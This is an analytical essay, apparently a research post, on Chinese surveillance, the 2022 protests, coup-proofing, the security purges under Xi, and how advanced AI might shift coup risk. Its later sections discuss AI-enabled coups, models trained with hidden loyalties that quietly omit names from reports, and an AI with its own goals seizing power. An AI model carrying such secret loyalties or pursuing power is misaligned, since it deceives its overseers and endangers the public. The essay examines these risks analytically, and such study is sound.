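People can also change what they say more easily than they can change their faces. They may invent code words or talk in person at home. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that new surveillance makes people more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. If surveillance with language models follows the same pattern, a study of only its first year will overstate its effectiveness. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, shows with a theoretical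 model that surveillance can sometimes even help citizens coordinate against the government.

The official 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025 doesn't show whether warnings lead to force or whether this stops protest, and the cause of the fall hasn't been tested. A city could have fewer burglaries and more strikes in the same year, perhaps because of an economic slump.

### The protests of November 2022

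On 24 November 2022, ten people died in a fire in a tower block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people blamed the strict pandemic lockdown for the deaths. Two days later, a crowd gathered in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, and protests spread to other cities. Weber says they were thought to be the largest protests against the government since 1989. China had already spent two decades building digital surveillance, but this surveillance failed to prevent the protests.

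Part of the failure was in detection. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contain no words for software to search for. They were angry about something that had happened to nearly everyone, so most of them probably weren't on any blacklist, and a system that monitors known troublemakers can do little to detect them.

The other part had little to do with technology. Pei told Cheung that the protests started on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that people in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks a government that doesn't crack down within the first 24 hours will face copycat protests. A modern language model might have detected the anger on the Thursday night and perhaps interpreted the blank paper correctly. But if officials in Shanghai still had to wait for Beijing to decide, much of the extra warning would have been wasted.

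Identification afterwards went better for the authorities. They detained or put pressure on some of the people who had taken part. Cameras and phone records are well suited to this, because police know where the crowd was and only have to work out who was in it, though Anastasopoulos and Lian don't establish how the police found each person. By then the protesters had some of what they wanted. On 7 December the government announced its biggest loosening of pandemic rules since the outbreak began. (The economy was suffering too, so the protests weren't the only reason.)

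Two years later the police had better tools and faced a much friendlier crowd. Students in Henan province began cycling through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings for breakfast. Weber writes that the authorities had AI, drones and cameras to watch the rides for weeks, but were still shocked when tens of thousands joined in. The students carried national flags and had no obvious complaint. A model searching their messages for grievances would have found very little, but the police could have seen the crowd coming by counting rental bikes on the road to Kaifeng.

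## Why rulers divide their armed bodies, and what AI changes

Any armed body strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites earlier research finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Software that can identify the organisers of a protest can also identify which generals have been meeting socially. Whether a leader finds this useful or alarming depends on whether the leader trusts the police.

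Many rulers keep several armed bodies apart so that none can seize power alone, a practice called counterbalancing. Such a ruler won't simply give the best AI to whichever body would use it best.

### Armies that guard against armies

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) studies how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stayed in power. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took over and was still president when Quinlivan wrote almost three decades later. All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same religious group. They built a second army beside the regular one and set up several security agencies, which watched the army and each other and had separate channels to the leader. They also encouraged regular officers to concentrate on professional skills, and spent heavily on all these measures.

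The second army has to be loyal enough, and close enough to the palace, to stop disloyal troops from getting there, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan argues that it needs the same kinds of weapons as the regular army, or the generals won't take it seriously, and that it should report to the ruler outside the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put National Guard brigades between the army and the capital.

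A ruler's guard can grow until he wants protection from it, as Iraq's Republican Guard did. It had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. Saddam Hussein needed better troops as the war went on, so he expanded the guard to 28 brigades and began recruiting well beyond his own circle. After the Gulf War he formed the Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting him from the ordinary Republican Guard.

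Rulers can also run out of people to trust. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up 12 percent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order by force can take as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, as it did in Northern Ireland.

### What division costs

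A divided security system may be bad at dealing with the public. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that rulers have to choose whether to prepare for a coup or for unrest. Rival bodies that recruit from narrow, loyal groups protect best against a coup, but they gather poorer intelligence and tend to use more violence against the public. A single coordinated body that recruits from all of society is best at containing unrest, because it knows much more about ordinary people and can pick out a few organisers and warn them off. A regime can switch designs, as Chile's military government did in 1977 when it moved from several uncoordinated agencies to a single one.

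The unified services may have gathered better intelligence partly because they were far bigger. By Greitens's figures, Taiwan had one internal security officer for every 132 people and East Germany had one for every 166, while Saddam's Iraq, with its many competing agencies, had one for every 5,090. AI could let a small service read as much as a big one.

Some rulers counterbalance the army by keeping other armed bodies outside military command. De Bruin tested whether this prevents coups, using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explains that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. But the army may resent the other bodies, and the resentment can provoke new attempts. Attempts are also more likely to turn into civil wars. De Bruin's earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état*, uses 16 case studies to explain why the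 coups fail. Plotters have trouble coordinating across separate forces, but coups fail more because some soldiers have a reason to fight back, such as members of a presidential guard who can expect a new ruler to disband them.

The type of new force also seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found more coup attempts in the year after a ruler created a popular militia or an intelligence service, but no clear change after a ruler created a presidential guard or a militarised police force. De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, since a ruler who senses a coup coming has reason to create a new force.

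De Bruin's findings are less encouraging for rulers than Quinlivan's, and they rest on broader evidence. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so it is hard to tell whether their methods saved them. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that such methods give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, also doubts that counterbalancing is a good way to prevent coups.

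### What the guardians know

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a strong army is dangerous in itself. In their mathematical model, a general decides whether to overthrow the ruler, and whoever rules afterwards faces an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a popular uprising. Each side's chance of winning a fight depends on its share of the total strength. For example, a general with strength 3 beats a palace guard with strength 1 three times in four.

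This example uses McMahon and Slantchev's formula with invented numbers. Supreme power is worth 1 to the general and keeping his job is worth 0.4. He loses 0.2 if he attempts a coup, whether or not it succeeds. If the outside threat has a strength of 1, he would beat it 75 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30, and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.2, or about 0.36, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 9, he would beat it only 25 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.10 and a coup about −0.14, so he stays loyal, because any government he seized would probably fall to the threat.

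A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore give the general enough troops to deal with it and still keep him loyal. A problem arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler prepares for a huge uprising but the general knows the country is calm, the general has troops to spare for a coup.

AI could make this gap wider or narrower. If only the police can see that protests are fading, they can ask for more money and powers than they need. If the leader has a separate feed of the same data, the police can't exaggerate the threat so easily. This gives the leader a reason to want direct access to police records even if local police handle protests well.

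Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mostly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to defend the existing regime against mass protests. This gives rulers another reason to prefer the preventive repression that Pei describes.

### How China divides its forces

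By Quinlivan's standards, Xi Jinping doesn't have much of a parallel army. Since the 2018 reform, the People's Armed Police has been under the Central Military Commission, like the army, so De Bruin would hardly count it as a counterweight. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security are outside military command, but neither has the heavy weapons to fight the army.

China does keep information and force apart. The civilian agencies hold most of the files on ordinary people, and the CMC commands nearly all the heavily armed units. A police minister who wanted to seize power therefore couldn't send in troops, while a general would have to ask the police for many of the addresses. If the army had a copy of the police records and a model to search them, it could find those addresses without the police.

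By Greitens's theory, the civilian side looks better designed to handle unrest than to stop coups. The police recruit from all over the country, and the party's political-legal commissions coordinate them with state security and the courts. Xi seems to deal with the risk of a coup mainly by replacing people. An anonymous analyst argues in Thoughts on China's *Another Round of Purges Exposes Political Upheaval in PLA* that Xi's security now depends more on a balance of power and fear within the system than on loyal friends protecting him on every side.

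Unlike most of the countries in this research, China is ruled by a party that won power in a civil war with its own army. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, found that African regimes founded by rebels rarely broke down and had fewer coups than other dictatorships. They think this is because the leader and the commanders learned to trust each other during the fighting and kept sharing power afterwards. China's wartime commanders are dead, but some of the bond between them survived between their families, though Xi's recent purges have weakened it.

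### Purges in the four bodies

The police ministry's big purge came between two rounds of purges in the army. In April 2020 the party's discipline commission began investigating Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security who had run the ministry's political policing bureau. It later accused him of enormous political ambition and of building a clique to control important departments. In September 2022 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes, manipulating the stock market and illegally owning guns. State television named the former police chiefs of Shanghai, Chongqing and Shanxi province as members of his clique.

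The party accuses many people it wants to remove of forming cliques, so the charge against Sun deserves some caution. If the charge was true, Sun got around counterbalancing by making friends in several cities' police forces at once. Wang Xiaohong became minister in 2022, while the party was still punishing Sun's associates, and he was still minister on 17 November 2026, when Xinhua reported that he had met his Vietnamese counterpart. The ministry gained at least two new vice-ministers around then. Xinhua reported that Lyu Wuqin was appointed in November, and the Hong Kong China News Agency reported in September that Qin Yunbiao, who also runs Beijing's police, was a new vice-minister.

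Much less is public about the MSS. Ma Jian, a vice-minister who came under investigation in 2015, was sentenced to life in prison in 2018. In November 2026 a court sentenced Gao Yichen to 11 years in prison for taking more than 60.4 million yuan in bribes. PrimaMedia's *Former security chief gets 11 years for $9M bribery* describes him as a former deputy head of the "national security department", which probably means the MSS. PrimaMedia is a regional Russian news site, so this is thin evidence. The case also doesn't show that Xi distrusts the ministry's current leaders.

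The PAP has lost two commanders to purges. The authorities detained Wang Jianping for bribery in 2016. Caixin's *China's Top Legislature Ousts Four More Generals in Widening Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2025) reports that Wang Chunning, who took over the force in late 2020, disappeared from public view in late 2024 and lost his seat in the national legislature in September 2025. A few months before he disappeared, he had published an article calling for systematic measures against corruption. By the time he lost his seat, Lieutenant General Cao Junzhang was acting commander. ThePrint lists Wang Chunning among the officers whom the party later expelled.

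Thoughts on China suggests that Wang's real offence was political. His career had overlapped with those of two other fallen generals, He Weidong and Miao Hua, and the 2018 reform had removed some of the PAP work that offered the best chances for bribery. The PAP's leaders are also among the few people in China who keep plans for moving large numbers of armed men into the capital.

The army's purge is by far the largest. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. Another 65 had missed meetings they should have attended or seemed to be in trouble for other reasons. Of the 47 officers who held the top rank in 2022 or later, 41 were in one of these two groups. This is Xi's second round of army purges, and it began around 2023. In the first, during his first five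 years in power, he removed two former vice-chairmen of the CMC and two sitting members.

In January 2026 the purge reached Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the CMC, whose family had long been close to Xi's. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. Zhang Youxia formally lost his seat in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The commission had seven members in 2023, as China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People’s Liberation Army* notes. By October 2026 it had two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who joined the party's Politburo that month, ABC News reports.

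Zhang Shengmin and Zhang Shuguang both became known for investigating other officers. Zhang Shuguang was one of two men promoted to full general in July, which brought the number of active generals from four to six. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026) reads the promotions as a sign that, for now, Xi cares more about controlling the army than about using it abroad.

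Seats in the national legislature give a rougher count that runs later into 2026. The army and the PAP together had 281 delegates in March 2023. By February 2026 they had 243, according to Firstpost's *China removes nine military officials ahead of annual political meeting* (2026). Saxena's *No One Left Behind* reports that another six PLA officers lost their seats in June. Some of the missing delegates may have died or left for ordinary reasons.

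| Body | Known removals of senior people | Period | Main weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | At least four serving or former vice-ministers, including Sun Lijun | 2013–2021 | Leaves out local police chiefs |
| MSS | At least two serving or former vice-ministers | 2015–2026 | Secrecy; one case rests on a vague job title |
| PAP | Two commanders | 2016–2025 | Leaves out lower ranks |
| PLA | 36 generals and lieutenant generals, and 65 possible cases | 2022 to February 2026 | Includes some PAP officers; many cases unconfirmed |

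These figures can't show which body Xi trusts most, because the PLA has far more senior posts than a ministry does. The timing of the purges doesn't show it either. Xi removed top generals in his first five years, purged the police leadership from 2020 and put an old colleague in charge of the police, then resumed purging the army around 2023. That could mean he now feels safer with the police, but he hasn't always kept trusting the people he chose himself. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of the 35 full generals and admirals he promoted from 2020 onwards seem to have come under investigation.

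The purges may also make China's armed forces slower to respond. In 2024 the army launched large exercises around Taiwan three or four days after events that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days once and 12 days another time. Lin and colleagues think missing commanders probably caused the delays. The Joint Staff Department, through which central ministries request the armed police, has lost its chief and probably four of his deputies. If a protest spread to ten cities now, officers new to their jobs might be handling those requests.

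One part of the PLA that matters for AI has kept its leadership fairly intact. As of February 2026, the leaders of the Cyberspace Force and the commander of the Information Support Force still had their posts. The PLA would probably need these people to run a large model on its own networks.

### The people closest to Xi

In a struggle at the top, a few thousand armed people in central Beijing could matter more than two million soldiers elsewhere. Thoughts on China lists the organisations that monitor, control or pass orders to the forces nearest Xi. The Central Guards Bureau protects the leaders and reports to the General Office of the party's Central Committee. The CMC has its own General Office. The Beijing Garrison and the PLA's Central Theatre Command have troops in or around the capital, and the PAP would almost certainly be central to any response to major unrest there.

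In September 2025 the leadership of most of these bodies was unclear or changing. The garrison's commander had become a deputy commander of the PAP, and the commander of the Central Theatre had missed a parade that he would normally have led. Han Shengyan has since taken command of the theatre. Outsiders don't seem to know exactly who runs the guards bureau, but it is small enough that Xi can probably find someone he trusts to run it.

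In the past, bodyguards have decided who ruled China. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, Wang Dongxing, who ran the leaders' guards, helped arrest Mao's widow and her three closest allies. The four had support in the propaganda departments and the Shanghai militia, but neither could help them that night. A small unit in the right building can beat much larger forces, and AI doesn't obviously change that.

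### When a ruler needs fewer people

Counterbalancing works because rulers and plotters need other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could end this need. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person could take power without persuading many others. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects would be best placed to try this.

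The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. AI has probably come closest to this in hacking, where it may already have reached that level. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, lists three things that would then make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal only to one leader, secret loyalties in AI that are hard to detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the most dangerous abilities.

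A loyal AI workforce would solve the problem that Quinlivan described in Syria. Xi's most trusted colleagues are people he worked with in Fujian and Zhejiang decades ago, and there are only so many of them. They can fill the top posts but can't read the reports of 2.6 million frontline police staff or check every general's phone calls. If each of them could direct thousands of AI agents, a few dozen people might do much of the supervision that now takes large ministries, whose officials might be disloyal.

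Secret loyalties also endanger the leader. Suppose an engineer at a police supplier trains a model to leave one vice-minister's name out of every report on suspicious meetings. Because the model would otherwise work perfectly, the leader might never find out. A body that depends on outside engineers, as Shanghai's police plan to, would have trouble ruling this out.

One good objection to the whole argument is that power still depends on people being physically present. Robots haven't replaced the people who guard doors and fly helicopters, and those people can still refuse orders. The objection is strong in 2026 but will weaken as police and armies buy more robots.

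Another objection is that a plotter might not be able to trust the AI. A commenter on a LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power with AI have to rely on it completely, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. An AI with goals of its own would then have a good chance to take power for itself. Xi has investigated most of the generals he promoted, so he may be slow to trust an AI that nobody fully understands. A desperate plotter might be less careful.

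It may also be hard for one group to keep the abilities to itself. The police, the army and the MSS can all download the same open-weight models, so each could use AI to watch the others. For exclusive access, a group would need a model that a company hasn't released, or far more chips than everyone else.

### A model with three bodies

A simple example compares the effect of AI with that of a change in command. Suppose plotters need the army, the armed police and the leaders' bodyguards to join them or at least stand aside, and each body has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, whatever the others do. The plotters' chance of success is 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If AI can do the work of one body, they need only two agreements, and their chance rises to 25 percent. If one command decides for all three, they need only one agreement, and their chance is 50 percent.

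So putting three bodies under one command helps the plotters more than replacing one of the bodies with AI does. AI would have to replace two of them to help the plotters as much.

Anyone the plotters approach might also report them. If each approach has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot, all three go undetected about half the time, and the plot's chance of success falls to 6.4 percent. AI that monitors officers' messages and meetings could raise the chance of exposure per approach to, say, 50 percent.

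| Situation | No risk of exposure | 20% risk per approach | 50% risk per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate bodies | 12.5% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| AI replaces one body | 25% | 16% | 6.3% |
| One command decides for all three | 50% | 40% | 25% |

With these invented numbers, the two effects of AI almost cancel out. The plotters succeed 6.4 percent of the time before AI, and 6.3 percent of the time if AI replaces one body and also makes each approach riskier. Whether AI makes the leader safer therefore depends a lot on who has it. A leader who holds the monitoring system gets the benefit shown in the last column. If the head of the police holds it and joins the plot, the leader may get no warning.

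The same calculation applies to a leader who wants three bodies to carry out an order they hate, such as firing on a crowd. Replacing one of them with AI doubles the chance that they all obey. This puts the crowd in more danger, because one fewer group of people might refuse.

In China, the bodies probably do not decide independently. The army and the PAP take orders from the same commission, officers have moved between them, and everyone in Beijing hears the same rumours. If one body's decision to join a plot convinces the others that the leader will fall, each of the others might join 80 percent of the time. The plot would then succeed in 32 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), more often than if AI had replaced one body and the rest had decided independently.

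Rivalry has the opposite effect. De Bruin's cases suggest that members of one force resist because they expect to lose out if another force wins. If the army's decision to join made the PAP and the bodyguards only 30 percent likely to follow, the plotters would succeed 4.5 percent of the time. Nobody can measure which effect is stronger in China, but the purges probably weaken both, since officers who fear investigation are less likely to trust each other or to take risks for anyone.

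### Three places to put the AI

Xi could spread advanced AI among rival bodies, give the best systems to one he trusts, or keep the technology at the centre of the party.

Spreading advanced AI across the armed bodies would take the least effort, because it's roughly what is happening already. Police bureaus buy their own systems, the army buys its own, and the MSS probably does too. No single body gets a decisive lead, and each can look for plots in the others. Greitens describes the drawback, which is that separate systems may miss a protest that a combined one would notice. AI could reduce that risk if the bodies shared data without sharing commanders, though somebody would have to run the shared system. Rival AIs could also produce a lot of false accusations. If the MSS and military intelligence each earn credit for exposing disloyal officers, their models will probably flag loyal ones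 too.

Giving the best AI to one body would be the most efficient choice against unrest. The police would gain most from it, since they have the records and Wang Xiaohong has known Xi for decades. But giving it to them would recreate the danger that the Sun Lijun case revealed, with much better tools. The army would be a riskier choice, because it could add a population-wide surveillance system to the force it already has. The MSS has fewer armed people and answers to the central leadership, which makes it safer for Xi in one respect. But its job is spying, so the other bodies might fear it most.

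Which body controls advanced AI would matter less if Xi could trust his own appointees, but his record suggests he can't. He turned against Zhang Youxia despite their families' friendship, and against He Weidong after promoting him rapidly. He therefore seems unlikely to leave the country's most powerful surveillance system under one minister for ten years.

Keeping the best model at the party centre would give Xi more control. A party office could hold the model and let the police, the MSS and the army use it through accounts that the office can monitor and switch off. Command of troops would stay where it is. No ministry could keep the model running during a quarrel with Xi, and he could compare what each body asked the model with what that body told him. The General Office is an obvious candidate because it already oversees the leaders' bodyguards. The political-legal commission has more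 experience with police data, but giving it the model would help the civilian security bodies far more than the army.

However, a model that serves millions of police and soldiers needs data centres, engineers and a secure network, so a few hundred technicians would have access to nearly everyone's secrets. Xi would need someone to watch these new guardians, much as Saddam needed a special guard to protect him from the Republican Guard. The system would also give plotters a single target. If they captured it, or persuaded the person with the passwords, they would gain what they now need several armed bodies to provide.

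The other bodies might also resist. De Bruin found that coup attempts rise after a ruler creates a new intelligence service, which suggests a similar risk here, though the comparison is imperfect because a computing centre isn't an armed force. If a central system read their messages, generals who had just lost most of their colleagues might suspect that it was preparation for the next purge.

For a leader who fears both crowds and generals, the party centre looks like the best of the three options in principle. It gives him much of the intelligence that Greitens associates with a unified service without putting the armed bodies under one commander. But in the next year or two, AI is more likely to be spread across several bodies, because that requires no decision and no new institution. Xi will have more reason to build a central system as models get better at the work that people in the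 security services do now.

Succession makes the central option harder. When Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership, he stayed on as CMC chairman for two years. Lin and colleagues write that this hamstrung his successor, Hu Jintao. If Xi hands over the party but keeps control of the AI, he could use it to watch the next leader's every meeting. If he dies suddenly, a system built to obey only him will have no owner, and the staff in the building where it is housed will probably reach it first.
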